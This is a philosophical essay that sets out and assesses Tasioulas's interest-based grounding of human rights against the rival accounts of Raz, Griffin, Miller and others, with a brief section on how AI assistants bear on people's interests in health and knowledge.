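# Human Rights Grounded in Several Basic Interests, and What They Require of AI Developers and Assistants

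## What does it mean to ground a human right in human interests?

Human rights are moral rights that every human being has simply by being human, whether or not any law recognises them. The rights not to be tortured or enslaved are the standard examples. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, includes many more, including a right to paid holidays. Philosophers who agree that human rights exist disagree about what makes them exist. Some point to human dignity, basic needs, the capacity to choose one's own life, or God. Others start from interests, the things that make a human life go better, such as health, knowledge, friendship and play. The philosopher John Tasioulas has developed the interest-based account most fully, mainly in a chapter of Ernst and Heilinger's *The Philosophy of Human Rights* (2012) and in the essay *On the Foundations of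 Human Rights* (2015).

### Interests, rights and duties

A loss can set back a person's interests without violating her rights. Suppose two people apply for the last decent job in a town, and the better candidate gets it in a fair competition. The loser's life goes worse, because good work is worth having, but neither the winner nor the employer has broken an obligation to her. If the employer had instead thrown away her application because of her religion, she would still be unemployed, but she would also have a complaint against a particular person. The employer owed her fair consideration and would have violated her right by denying it.

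The fair competition example comes from Tasioulas's chapter in Ernst and Heilinger, which also gives a harder case. A stranger will die without a kidney, and you have a healthy one to spare but keep it. The stranger's interest in staying alive could hardly be stronger, but Tasioulas thinks it does not follow that you have wronged anyone. So the strength of an interest does not by itself produce a right.

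Tasioulas writes that something is an interest of yours if its fulfilment makes your life better in some respect. The phrase "in some respect" allows for conflict among interests. Playing cricket can improve your life in one way but make it worse overall if the afternoon would have been better spent on something else. An interest does not depend on your wanting the thing or believing that it is good for you.

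A right always comes with a duty on someone else's part. Kramer explains this in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights*, drawing on the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. If John has a right that Mary pay him £100, then Mary owes John a duty to pay it, and if she owes him that duty, he has the right. But some duties are owed to nobody in particular, and these have no matching right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights gives the example of a rich person who gives nothing to charity. She may act wrongly, but no particular poor person can say that she has wronged him. If she broke a duty she owed to someone, that person would normally have a claim to an apology and compensation.

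Not every good reason to help somebody amounts to a duty, and Tasioulas's chapter in Ernst and Heilinger gives three marks that tell the two apart:

- A duty is categorical. It binds people whatever they happen to want, and nobody can escape it, or make it lighter, by ceasing to care.
- A duty is exclusionary. It outweighs some competing reasons and removes others from consideration altogether.
- Breach of a duty makes blame fitting, if the person who breaks it is responsible for the act and has no justification or excuse. Onlookers may blame him, the victim may resent him, and he ought to feel guilt and make amends. In some cases the political community may punish him.

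The exclusionary mark is the least familiar of these. A government could perhaps make its country richer by assigning the ablest citizens to the jobs where they would produce most. Greater wealth is ordinarily a good reason for a policy, but Tasioulas argues that the citizens' right to choose their own occupation mostly excludes this reason from consideration instead of outweighing it.

The marks explain why a right is harder to override than an interest, and why the distinction matters. James Griffin, who grounds human rights in people's capacity to choose and pursue their own lives, holds that a just prison sentence violates a murderer's human right to liberty, but that justice outweighs the violation. Tasioulas finds this strained. Prison damages the murderer's interest in liberty, but if every such damage counted as a violation, states would be justifiably violating human rights every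 day, and calling something a human rights violation would carry far less weight.

### Raz's definition and the will theory

Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher on whom Tasioulas draws, connects the three ideas in a definition from *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On this definition, a being has a right if it is capable of having rights and if some aspect of its well-being is, other things being equal, "a sufficient reason for holding some other person(s) to be under a duty". The capacity condition admits only beings whose existence and well-being matter in themselves, such as a child but not a bucket of water. (Raz treats artificial agents such as corporations separately.) The words "other things being equal" allow other considerations, such as cost, to defeat a claim. The losing candidate has a real interest in work, but it is not a sufficient reason to oblige a better candidate to withdraw.

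Raz's definition belongs to the interest theory of rights, which holds that rights serve to protect or advance their holders' interests. Its main rival is the will theory, whose defenders include Kant and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. On Kramer's formulation of the will theory, you hold a right only if you are competent and authorised to control whether another person's duty exists and whether anyone enforces it. Hart called a person with this kind of control "a small-scale sovereign". A lender, for example, can cancel a debt before it falls due. If the borrower defaults, she can sue or let the matter drop, and if a court orders payment, she can insist on the money or forgo it.

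Will theorists have to conclude that newborn babies and adults in comas have no rights, not even the right not to be tortured, because they cannot control anyone's duties, for example by cancelling a debt. The interest theory avoids this problem because a baby's life can plainly go better or worse. One proposed fix for the will theory is to let parents or guardians exercise this control on the baby's behalf. But according to the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders struggle to explain what acting on behalf of another right-holder means without assuming that the baby has the right, which is the point in dispute. The will theory also has trouble with rights that their holders cannot give up, such as the right not to be enslaved, which seems to be one of the most important rights people have.

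A will theorist can consistently accept that babies have no rights and hold that adults still have weighty duties concerning them. But this position fits human rights badly, because the point of those rights is that nobody has to qualify for them. Tasioulas holds that a newborn, or a person with advanced dementia, has the same basic moral status as a scientific genius, because that status comes from belonging to the human species, not from how well someone exercises its typical capacities.

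The interest theory also has weaknesses. If your spouse holds the winning lottery ticket, you have a strong interest in the payout but no right to claim it from the lottery. Raz raised another case, a journalist's right to keep sources secret, which he thought rests on the public's interest in an independent press. The philosopher Frances Kamm replied that if other people's interests explain the right, the journalist's own interest cannot be sufficient to ground it, though the definition requires it to be.

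Cruft (2015), in *Human Rights as Individualistically Justified*, agrees with Kamm and thinks that nobody's interest in a pen is important enough on its own to justify property rights over it. But he concludes that Raz's definition, which fails for rights in general, does much better for the rights people have just by being human, and this helps an interest-based account of human rights. My interest in keeping my body whole is enough to require you not to dismember me, whoever else benefits. Cruft allows that a need, a freedom or a status could justify a right in the same way as an interest. Free expression is an awkward case because it is on every standard list of human rights, yet Raz thought that its justification depends partly on the common good. Cruft thinks that each person's own stake in taking part in public debate is enough to justify it.

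### What a human right is and what grounds it

Tasioulas distinguishes what the term "human right" means from what grounds such a right. He compares this to the way someone can know what a unicorn is and deny that any exist. The term means a moral right that all human beings have in virtue of their humanity. The grounds are whatever makes it the case that there is such a right to, say, health care. A religious believer and an atheist can agree on the meaning and disagree about the grounds. If interests were part of the definition, a believer who named a different ground would be wrong by definition, and the two would no longer be talking about the same thing.

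For Tasioulas, the content of a right is the content of the duties that go with it, and interests explain why people have those duties. Grounding a right in an interest is therefore different from identifying the right with the interest. On what he calls the reductive view, a human right to health just means that health is good for everyone. That view makes it easy to see why lists of human rights keep growing, since many things are good for everyone. But it implies that the word "right" adds nothing, and it loses the idea that someone who violates a right has done wrong. Illness damages health every day without anybody violating a right. Getting from an interest to a right takes a four-step argument, in which the interest has to be important enough to justify duties and the duties have to be feasible.

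Critics suspect that grounding rights in interests permits too much. Three people have more at stake than one, so it might seem right to torture one innocent person to save three others from torture. Tasioulas replies that this objection assumes the only proper response to interests is to maximise their total fulfilment, which an interest theorist need not accept. He then adds a second ground, human dignity, by which he means the equal moral status of every human being. Because each person matters in herself, he argues, nobody may treat her interests as separate from her and add them to other people's. The reply is reasonable, but it relies a good deal on dignity. Interests explain what the right against torture protects, but much of the explanation for why three people's interests cannot simply outweigh one person's comes from equal status.

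The definition of a human right is contested. On what Tasioulas calls the orthodox view, human rights are moral rights that people hold in virtue of their humanity. The introduction to Ernst and Heilinger's volume contrasts this with a political view. On political views, part of what makes something a human right is its role in politics, such as limiting the sovereignty of states. Raz himself came to hold a view of this sort. Tasioulas objects that anarchists and supporters of a world government appeal to human rights to argue against states or the system of states, which would be odd if the idea of a human right already contained a reference to them. Defenders of political views answer that their view stays closer to how governments, courts and campaigners have used human rights since 1945.

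### In what sense the account is naturalistic

Whether Tasioulas's account is naturalistic depends on what the word means. Some philosophers use it for the claim that human rights follow logically from value-free facts about human nature alone, a claim Tasioulas rejects. Biological facts, such as that human beings feel pain and die without food, do not entail that anyone must refrain from torture. That conclusion also requires the value judgements that pain makes a life go worse and that the person in pain matters. Tasioulas complains that the philosopher Richard Rorty wrongly attributed the value-free version to everyone who thinks that human rights have an objective basis, and then used it to dismiss the search for foundations.

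He thinks human rights are natural in the sense that people can discover them by ordinary moral reasoning, helped where necessary by empirical, philosophical and legal knowledge. They don't need divine revelation to do this, and the rights don't have to be created by a legislature or social convention. In his view, the rights on modern lists belong to all human beings living under modern conditions, with developed legal systems and advanced technology, so he is not committed to saying that cavemen had a right to a fair trial.

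Tasioulas suggests that values may count as natural facts if philosophers stop limiting nature to what the natural sciences use in their explanations. Suppose someone comes to believe that slavery is unjust. If the best explanation of how she came to believe it leaves no room for denying that slavery is unjust, then the injustice of slavery helps explain her belief, and on this test it is an objective feature of the world. Tasioulas's account of human rights does not depend on this idea. It does require that health and friendship give people real reasons to act, whether or not those reasons are called natural.

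### Why the question reaches AI

AI assistants, systems that answer people in ordinary language and can act for them through other software, now bear on several of the interests that Tasioulas lists. People ask them about symptoms, use them to study and talk to them for company. OpenAI says its assistant, ChatGPT, has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said that over the past year users had started asking it about health and money, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

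Having many users does not in itself create a duty. When an assistant gives someone a bad answer about a rash, it sets back her interest in health, much as losing a fair competition for a job sets back a candidate's interest in work. Whether anyone has wronged her depends on whether someone owed her a better answer.

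## How does the argument get from an interest to a right?

To show that someone owed the person with the rash a better answer, an interest theorist has to argue from that person's interest in health to someone else's duty. Tasioulas sets out a general form for such arguments in his 2015 essay and offers it as the basic way to establish that a human right exists.

### The four steps

Let X stand for whatever the right is a right to, such as freedom from torture, access to health care or a chance to take part in politics. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

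1. In a given historical setting, having X serves one or more basic interests of every human being, simply because they are human.
2. For each human being, the interest in having X is important enough to make a case for duties on others to respect, protect or advance it.
3. Those duties are feasible, given the general and fairly fixed facts of human nature and social life in that setting.
4. So every human being in that setting has a right to X.

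The case made at step 2 is provisional because it takes into account only the people who would hold the right. A proposed duty fails at this step if nobody could fulfil it for all of them at once. Step 3 adds the burden on those who would bear the duty and the harm to other rights and values. Tasioulas calls the two steps together the threshold. An interest that does not cross it may still give people reasons to help, but it does not ground a right.

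Every human being holds the right, but it doesn't necessarily impose duties on all of them. The duties can also vary. For example, one country might provide health care through public hospitals and another through compulsory insurance. For Tasioulas, it is still one human right if each country has a duty to secure the same level of access to care for everybody.

Some rights can be derived from rights already established, without going through the four steps again. A right to food follows from a right to an adequate standard of living, and a right to political advocacy follows from a right to free speech.

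Applying these steps takes judgement. Tasioulas doubts that philosophers can say much in the abstract about where the threshold lies, and he offers no test for it. He also thinks that moral reasoning can leave the content of a right partly unsettled, so that law or convention has to fill it in. For example, moral argument might establish a right to a fair trial without settling how many weeks a defendant should have to prepare.

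### What makes an interest basic

The interests in step 1 have five features:

- They are objective, so they don't depend on what a person wants or believes. An unwilling pupil may be better off for the knowledge that his teachers force on him.
- They are standardised, which means that one describes them for an ordinary person in a modern society and ignores some individual variation. Achievement, which Tasioulas understands as doing something difficult in a way that merits admiration, is on the list even though a few people have a psychological make-up that keeps them from attempting anything challenging.
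- They are plural. No single value, such as pleasure, underlies them all. The rights to education, work and leisure rest largely on knowledge, accomplishment and play respectively, and a single right can rest on several interests.
- They are open-ended. If interests don't depend on what people think, people may have overlooked some. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, for example, counts living in relation to animals, plants and the natural world among the central elements of a human life. Tasioulas doesn't name this interest, but he could add it if further reflection supported it.
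- They are holistic, because one can't fully understand an interest apart from the others. Friends care about how each other's lives are going, so friendship involves health, knowledge and the rest. Whether a feat counts as an achievement depends partly on whether the goal was worth reaching.

Standardisation causes a small problem for the argument. Step 1 concerns all human beings, but achievement isn't strictly an interest of a person who can't engage in challenging activities. If he has a right to work based on achievement, that right is based on an interest he doesn't have. Perhaps this matters little, since work serves other interests too, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that each person's own interests ground that person's rights.

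The holistic feature creates a risk of circularity. Some interests have moral content, and if the interest in friendship or in being a parent already included having one's rights respected, step 1 would assume what step 4 is supposed to prove. Tasioulas therefore lets the moral side of an interest count mainly for how it benefits the person herself. For example, a mother's life goes better if she can meet her responsibilities to her children.

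Freedom shows how closely the interests are connected. Tasioulas defines it as using one's reason to choose and pursue worthwhile goals from a broad enough range. Being allowed to drive the wrong way down a one-way street doesn't make anyone freer in this sense, because it isn't a worthwhile option. Freedom changes the other goods, so a marriage the couple chose has a value that an arranged one lacks. Griffin goes further, holding that nothing counts as an accomplishment unless the person chose it. Tasioulas agrees that forcing people to pray probably does nothing for them, but he thinks even a forced marriage can contain real friendship.

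### Three lists of basic goods

In step 1, Tasioulas lists health, physical security, autonomy, understanding, friendship, achievement and play, followed by "etc." His view is an objective-list theory, which holds that a life goes well by containing various goods, whatever the person's attitude to them. He cites Nussbaum and the legal philosopher John Finnis as others who hold such a theory.

Finnis's *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability or friendship, practical reasonableness and religion. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) lists ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment.

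All three lists include friendship, knowledge and play. Finnis names each of them, while Nussbaum names play, puts friendship under affiliation, and covers knowledge under the senses, imagination and thought. The lists differ on other interests. Finnis lists religion and beauty separately, and only Tasioulas does so for achievement.

Nussbaum's list also has a different purpose, which is to set out what people should be able to do. A government that secures the capability for play has therefore done its part even if a citizen never plays. For Tasioulas, people have an interest in playing as well as in being able to play, and the threshold determines how much of this others must secure. The resulting duties will often be similar, since a duty to make people play would be hard to defend.

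Tasioulas disagrees with the economist Amartya Sen, who thinks that human rights protect some freedoms that don't serve our interests, such as the freedom to play trivial games or join a political demonstration. Sen imagines a "game maniac" who would be better off reading a serious newspaper. Tasioulas replies that a game can improve a life in one respect even if the newspaper would have improved it more, and that having the choice is itself good for the person. Demonstrations are harder to explain by interests, because someone who marches against an unjust war does it for the sake of justice. Here Tasioulas borrows Raz's view that well-being consists in wholehearted and successful engagement in worthwhile pursuits, which include advancing justice. This answer relies on a very broad sense of "interest", and Tasioulas concedes that it doesn't refute Sen.

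### Equal dignity as a second ground

Tasioulas thinks interests generate human rights partly because of whose interests they are. He therefore treats equal dignity as a ground just as fundamental as interests.

Tasioulas bases this status on human nature. Human beings have a characteristic kind of body and a limited life span. They perceive, remember and use language, and they can recognise reasons and act on them. On his view, belonging to the species is enough for this status, even for someone who lacks some of these capacities. He admits that this needs more explanation. It isn't obvious why someone who lacks these capacities should have a higher standing because other members of her species have them.

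Dignity, in this sense, is not a social or legal rank. The Stoics, Aquinas, Locke and Kant all believed in basic human equality, yet their doctrines excluded women from politics and accepted some forms of slavery. To show that these practices violate dignity, one has to argue from the status of having dignity to its consequences.

Dignity explains who can hold rights. For Raz, a being can hold rights only if its well-being matters for its own sake, and human beings meet this condition because of their dignity. Other beings may meet it in some other way, so Tasioulas leaves open the possibility that animals have rights.

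It also explains why one may not add up interests across people. A rule that let hospitals take organs from healthy people by force might fulfil more interests overall, since one person's organs could save several patients. Tasioulas argues that anyone who defends the rule on this ground treats people as mere locations where interests are fulfilled or unfulfilled. If each person matters in herself, fulfilling more interests among other people can't establish a right to her kidneys.

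Someone can fail to respect dignity without violating a human right. Tasioulas describes a man with a racist upbringing who disowns his prejudice but is cold to his black neighbours and dreads his child marrying a black person. He doesn't regard them as equals, but it would be odd to say that he has breached their rights. Neo-Nazis who desecrate a Jewish cemetery express contempt for the equal worth of the people buried there, but they arguably violate no human right of the dead, because it is hard to see how the dead can have interests that anyone could harm. These cases support the claim that human rights normally need to be grounded in both dignity and interests.

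Liosi (2017), in *Why Dignity is not the Foundation of Human Rights*, questions the views of dignity as a status and as a value, and proposes to justify human rights from duties instead. Dignity plays a smaller role in Tasioulas's theory than in one that rests human rights on dignity alone.

### The right against torture

Let X be freedom from torture. Torture attacks the victim's interests in life, health and freedom from pain. It also wears down their ability to make their own decisions and keep close relationships. Not every human being has all of these abilities, but a newborn who can't yet make decisions can still feel pain. So step 1 holds for everyone.

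Step 2 concerns whether this interest supports duties when we consider only the potential victim. Cruft (2015) suggests that your interest in not being tortured may be weighty enough to ground a duty not to torture you, whether or not that duty helps anyone else, and perhaps weighty enough that nothing could defeat the duty. Everyone can refrain from torture at the same time, so the duty is jointly possible. And freedom from torture is worth as much to you when others refrain out of duty as when they have no wish to hurt you.

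Step 3 concerns how much the duty would burden others. Refraining from torture takes no money or equipment, and it doesn't usually prevent anyone from meeting other obligations. The exception people usually raise is torture to prevent a catastrophe. Someone who accepts this exception can still hold that the right exists, because a right can resist ordinary trade-offs and yet give way when the alternative is disastrous enough. Duties to protect people from torturers, for instance by inspecting prisons, do cost money, and it is less clear how much protection each person can claim.

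The conclusion at step 4 is that every human being has a right not to be tortured, which includes at least a duty on others not to torture them. The example also shows why the account needs more than one interest. For most victims, pain is a direct reason for the duty, and a theory based only on the effect on their choices would be strange.

### What does "important enough" add?

For Tasioulas, the importance required in Step 2 is the specific kind that can generate a duty, so we can't decide whether an interest passes this step before asking about duties. Few things matter more to a good life than romantic love, but nobody has a right that others love her, because love given out of duty would not be the thing she wanted.

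This avoids a mistake but invites the complaint that step 2 is empty. If "important enough" means "important enough to make a case for a duty", then the step assumes what the argument was supposed to show. The complaint is fair insofar as calling an interest important adds no independent evidence. The evidence comes from the details of the case, such as how badly torture damages a person and the fact that a duty not to torture doesn't undermine what it protects. The step still imposes one general requirement. Raz held that an interest gives rise to a right only if the dutiful conduct would make a significant difference to that interest, so a trivial interest or a useless duty is not enough.

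The philosopher G. A. Cohen raised a related worry about Raz's theory. He thought that if the interest justifies the right so directly, it would be bizarre to call honouring the right a matter of justice but deny that satisfying the interest is a matter of justice too. Tasioulas answers with the example of health care. A government that denies someone an adequate standard of care damages her health and violates her right, but one that fails to give her the best care attainable may damage her health without violating any right.

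Preda (2024), in *Interest-Based Rights, Peremptoriness, and Exclusionary Reasons*, thinks that many people who argue for human rights skip this step. They show that something is valuable, such as artistic expression or being loved, and then assume a right to it. Raz had made the same complaint, but Preda argues that even Raz's own account of how interests ground rights doesn't lead to the kind of right its followers want.

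In her view, the duty comes first. If a person's interest outweighs competing reasons, somebody has a duty, and only then is there a right. Yet Raz's followers usually say that rights explain duties, which allows a single right to education to produce new duties as circumstances change. If the interest already explains the duty, it is unclear what the right adds. Tasioulas can accept much of this, because for him the content of a right is the content of its duties, and the right and duties arise together at step 4. We can still speak of a right to convey that the duties have a single object and are owed to a particular person.

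Preda also objects that, on Raz's view, rights would appear and disappear depending on how much the duties would burden others. Suppose a child is drowning and the only bystander could save her, but at a very great sacrifice. On Raz's view, that burden defeats the duty, so the child has no right that this bystander rescue her. Preda finds it more plausible that a drowning child always has a right to rescue and that bystanders sometimes infringe it justifiably. A follower of Raz could reply that the child keeps a general right that creates no duty here, but then the right seems to be nothing more than an interest.

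The four-step argument handles this better than Raz's definition does. Step 3 concerns general facts about a historical setting, so a single emergency doesn't abolish a right. When a right can't be honoured in a particular case, Tasioulas allows that infringing it may be justified, but the infringer then owes an apology and reparation. Recurring burdens can also limit what a right includes from the start. If rescue often puts rescuers in mortal danger, the right may be a right to be rescued when the risk to the rescuer is reasonable, and a bystander who would probably have drowned trying to save a child has not infringed it. That seems correct, since few people would think she owed the child's family an apology.

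Preda raises a further objection that is harder to answer. If all human beings have the same rights, and the burden of a duty can defeat it, then the only rights left may be those that every country can afford to secure, mostly rights to be left alone. Tasioulas can reply that countries may secure the same thing in different ways. That doesn't help if some countries can't afford any of these ways, and a reply would then have to say who else must pay.

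She also doubts that well-being can give rights the force people expect of them. Reasons of well-being are ordinarily weighed against one another, so a theory of rights has to explain why one of them should exclude its competitors and not merely outweigh them. Tasioulas makes this exclusion part of what a duty is, but it doesn't follow from his four steps. In one of his examples, a criminal has a right not to receive a heavier sentence than he deserves. A longer sentence might deter other criminals, but a judge should normally disregard that benefit. The criminal's interest in a shorter stay in prison, however strong, doesn't seem enough to explain why. His status as a person whom others may not use for their own ends explains it better, so here too an account of the right needs dignity as well as interests.

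### Does the account slide into maximising welfare?

Tasioulas's basic reply to this charge, given in Section 1, is that caring about interests doesn't commit anyone to maximising their total fulfilment. He points out that Finnis and Raz build theories of rights on interests without a principle of maximisation. Finnis thinks that principle doesn't make sense, because goods such as friendship and knowledge have no common measure by which to add them up.

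If the principle did apply, it would damage human rights. John Stuart Mill argues that basic rights are necessary for individual well-being. Samuel Freeman, in his chapter in Ernst and Heilinger, argues that even if Mill is right, it doesn't follow that giving everyone equal rights produces the greatest total well-being, because denying rights to a minority might produce more.

Grounding rights in freedom or status instead of interests wouldn't remove the problem. Someone who did so and then tried to minimise the number of violations would also torture one person to prevent the torture of three. The problem comes from maximising, which a theory of interests doesn't have to require.

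Kamm and the philosopher Thomas Nagel base rights on people's status. Kamm holds that people are highly inviolable, so others may not harm one person even to prevent several people from suffering the same harm. Nagel adds that equal status requires more than counting everyone's interests equally. But if inviolability is valuable, a maximiser can ask why we shouldn't violate one person so that fewer people are violated overall. Tasioulas's appeal to dignity faces the same question. He has to answer that dignity requires respect in how we treat each person and isn't something to maximise. This answer is plausible and fits the torture case, but it does more to describe the refusal to maximise than to justify it.

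Simpson (2019), in *Philosophical Foundations of Human Rights*, reviews the volume in which the essay appeared and reports a reply by Onora O'Neill. O'Neill doubts that Tasioulas can explain why people should resist routine trade-offs between rights, because he says too little about the duty-bearers. She argues that to know whether duties are jointly feasible, one must know who bears them, what they can do and what other duties they have. Simpson thinks that Tasioulas could meet the challenge within his own approach. He can already do so for the right against torture, since everyone bears the duty to refrain and can fulfil it. O'Neill's doubt has more force against rights to food or medical care, which require somebody to provide something.

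### Why does a breach wrong this person in particular?

Anyone may be angry at a torturer, but the victim has a special complaint, and it is her place to forgive him. Every right corresponds to a duty that somebody owes to the right-holder, but philosophers disagree about what makes a duty owed to a particular person.

For Tasioulas, a duty is directed to you if your interests alone make up the positive case for it. In his example, a judge may have a duty to show mercy to some repentant offenders, but they have no right to it, because an offender's own interest in a lighter sentence isn't enough to create the duty. The argument has to include wider benefits to the community. But the offender's own interests are enough to create a duty not to punish him more than he deserves, so excessive punishment wrongs him.

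This explanation narrows the list of human rights. In his 2015 essay, Cruft considers public goods such as hospitals and water treatment plants. One person's illness can't justify building a hospital, although the needs of thousands can. Cruft accepts that your grandfather's human right to medical care therefore doesn't include a right to have a hospital built. A government that fails to build a hospital it ought to have built may have acted wrongly without wronging him in particular.

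Rights that go with a role raise a different difficulty. Leif Wenar, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rights, has developed a theory of rights that starts from such cases. A judge has a right that politicians not interfere in her sentencing, and a teacher has a right that pupils hand in their work on time. The reasons for these rights are justice and education, not the good of the judge or the teacher.

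Cruft (2022), in *On Rights, Human Rights, and Property*, argues that such examples show that interests can't explain the direction of every duty. He thinks lawmakers can direct a duty wherever they like. They could pay child benefit to parents but make the state owe the duty to pay it to neighbours, or to the village cat. Non-payment would then legally wrong the cat. The law would be very odd, but Cruft thinks lawmakers are free to pass it. Joseph Bowen, who defends the interest theory, suggests treating such cases as imitations of real rights, where people pretend that the holder's interests ground the right. Cruft replies that nobody is pretending, since a judge's independence obviously exists for the sake of justice.

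His own theory explains a duty's direction by how the person who bears it ought to think. A duty is directed to you if part of what makes a case of it a model one is that the person who bears it sees the act as something to be done to you, and not merely as something to be done. You should likewise think of the act as something to be done to yourself. Simon May objects that this is circular. In his example, Subira must return a concertina to its owner, Obadiah, and has to fetch it from Thurgood first. If she must think of Obadiah in this way only because she owes the duty to him, the theory assumes what it was meant to explain.

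Cruft answers that the special way of thinking can have other sources, such as a law or a promise. For rights that exist before any law, he thinks the source is the importance of the right-holder's own good, and he accepts that the interest theory accurately explains their direction. On Tasioulas's view, human rights are rights of this kind. The examples of judges and teachers are therefore a serious problem for an interest theory of all rights, but not for its explanation of why torture wrongs the victim.

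## Why several interests rather than one?

Step 1 of Tasioulas's argument lets any basic interest count towards a human right. By contrast, Griffin counts only the interest in choosing and pursuing one's own life, and the political philosopher David Miller counts only basic needs. Tasioulas thinks that both their accounts also need something like steps 2 and 3, so he disagrees with them about which parts of a good life can ground a human right.

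### Griffin's agency account and Miller's needs account

In *On Human Rights* (2008), Griffin argues that human life is distinctive because people form pictures of a good life, often only on a small scale, and try to live by them. He calls this capacity normative agency and holds that human rights exist to protect it. To live as a normative agent, a person needs what Griffin calls autonomy, which means making up her own mind without someone else controlling her. She needs enough education, information and resources to have a real choice. She also needs liberty, which means nobody forcibly stops her from pursuing the life she thinks worthwhile.

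Agency alone often doesn't determine how far a right extends. Griffin therefore adds what he calls practicalities, facts about people and societies that help set a clear boundary. For example, people tend to overstep limits, so a right to security of the person probably has to include a generous safety margin.

Barry and Southwood (2011), in *What Is Special about Human Rights?*, reject this account but explain its appeal. It gives a simple answer to what makes human rights different from other moral rights. Someone who breaks a promise to you wrongs you but hardly threatens your standing as an agent, so she doesn't violate a human right. The account also sets sensible limits. On Griffin's view, you have a human right to the health you need to live as an agent, but not to the "highest attainable" standard of health that a 1966 United Nations covenant proclaims.

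Miller grounds human rights in the conditions that people everywhere need for a minimally decent life in their own society. His list includes food and water, clothing and shelter, physical security, health care, education, work and leisure, and freedom of movement, conscience and expression. This approach is attractive because people need these things even when they disagree about what makes a good life.

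Tasioulas doubts that either minimum is as clear as it looks. He asks why freedom of movement should be a condition of a decent life when taking part in democratic politics is not, and whether a decent life requires a university degree or only primary school. Griffin's standard of normative agency raises a similar problem. A slave meets it if it is just the ability to form intentions and act on them with some success, but it is no longer very modest if it requires a wide range of worthwhile options. Tasioulas suggests a charitable reading in which the bare capacity qualifies someone for human rights, which then protect both the capacity and its reasonably effective use.

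### Rights that the narrower accounts leave out

Tasioulas thinks a theory of human rights should broadly fit the practice that has developed since 1945, a requirement he calls fidelity in his chapter in Ernst and Heilinger. The theory may criticise parts of that practice and need not endorse every item on the official lists. But if it can't account for the central cases, it probably isn't a theory of human rights.

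Griffin's account has trouble with infants. A newborn can't yet form a conception of a good life, and some people with profound mental disabilities never will, so Griffin concludes that they have no human rights. He adds that we have serious obligations to them of a different kind, and that words such as "murder" and "cruelty" can describe the wrong of harming them. Tasioulas finds it very hard to give up the belief that torturing a baby violates its human rights. He can explain that belief directly, because a baby has an interest in avoiding pain.

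Griffin's reply protects infants better than it may seem to, but it makes his position less stable. If we have a duty to a baby not to torture it, then on the usual understanding of rights the baby has a right not to be tortured, and it seems to have that right simply because of what it is. Griffin would then be withholding only the name "human right". His reason is that a narrower use of the term would be clearer, which is a claim about language and politics more than about what we owe to babies.

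Barry and Southwood raise a different case, racial discrimination. Discrimination can close off many options and make people's goals harder to reach, but Griffin says that human rights don't guarantee a good chance of achieving one's goals. He has two replies. The first is that members of different races are equally normative agents, so denying some of them the vote denies them equal rights. The second is that discrimination can damage people's self-image badly enough to undermine their agency. Barry and Southwood answer the second reply by imagining a group whose members have kept a strong sense of their own worth, perhaps because they have endured centuries of discrimination. Discrimination violates their human rights just as much. This seems right, and the first reply doesn't help Griffin much, because it rests on equal status rather than on any loss of agency.

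Miller has a similar difficulty with religion. He appeals to the need for freedom of conscience, or not having to live by values you can't endorse. This protects a person from forced worship, but Miller accepts that it doesn't give her a right to preach her religion or found a church. He also denies that the need for recognition supports a strong universal right against discrimination, since a society can meet that need by recognising people as members of status groups. Many people think human rights include much more than this, but women or religious minorities who are barred from public office may still have all their basic needs met.

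Tasioulas has more to draw on because he can appeal to every universal interest, but those interests must still pass steps 2 and 3 to establish the missing rights. He says it is an open question how far rights against discrimination pass them. His account also relies heavily on equal dignity here, because discrimination often expresses the idea that some people count for less than others. A longer list of interests is therefore only part of the reason his account does better on this point.

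### Getting the explanation right

Even when the narrower accounts support a standard right, they can give the wrong reason for it. Griffin says that torture violates a human right because severe pain leaves people "unable to decide for ourselves or to stick to our decision". But suppose a torturer wants nothing from his victim and hurts her for his own amusement. Her pain seems enough to make this a violation of her right.

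Someone defending Griffin could reply that he never denied that pain is bad. Many painful things violate no human right, and the attack on the victim's will might be what makes torture different. This is a reasonable explanation of what is special about interrogation under torture, but a less convincing one of the right itself, which protects people whether or not anyone is trying to break their will.

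Miller's account has the same fault on political rights. For him, rights to take part in politics matter if people need them to secure other things, such as bodily security and food. Whether they do is a disputed empirical question. If a dictator reliably kept everyone safe and fed but refused them any say, it would be hard to see what human right they lacked on Miller's account. Tasioulas thinks political rights also matter in themselves, and he would appeal to people's interests in autonomy and in identifying with their community.

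He also points out that Griffin relies on other interests in practice. In defending a human right to same-sex marriage, Griffin gives great weight to deep personal relationships and accomplishment. Griffin could reply that the right protects only the choice to marry, and that these goods explain why the choice matters. That reply works fairly well for marriage, since the right to marry includes a right to stay single, but it doesn't work for the right against torture, which is hardly about giving people a choice.

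### Does pluralism let in too many rights?

Griffin's best-known complaint about broader accounts is that they would let human rights "fill most of the domain of well-being". He gives the example of a marriage in which one partner treats the other coldly and callously for years, causing suffering that is, in total, much worse than a short period of physical torture. Griffin thinks this cruelty would violate a human right only if it began to undermine the other partner's ability to function as an agent. But if avoiding pain can ground human rights, as the pluralist says, it seems the cruelty must violate one.

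Tasioulas answers that spouses have many rights against each other because they are married, and a right that depends on a marriage is not a human right, however much its violation hurts. He allows that there may also be a general human right against cruel treatment, which some marital cruelty may violate, but the narrower rights between spouses would still not be human rights. He compares this to voting. Refusing a citizen of a democracy her vote may violate her human right to take part in politics, even though there is no human right to vote as such. Much of what is wrong with the callous spouse also has to do with trust, love and the commitment to a shared life, which no list of rights captures very well.

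The reply deals with ordinary coldness. It does commit the pluralist to saying that very cruel spouses may violate human rights, but this is not a problem, since Griffin agrees about cases that destroy a person's agency. The limit he sets seems harder to defend. If two victims suffer equally but only one loses the ability to run her life, only she has a human rights complaint on his account. The other victim's strength of character would count against her, as it would in cases of discrimination.

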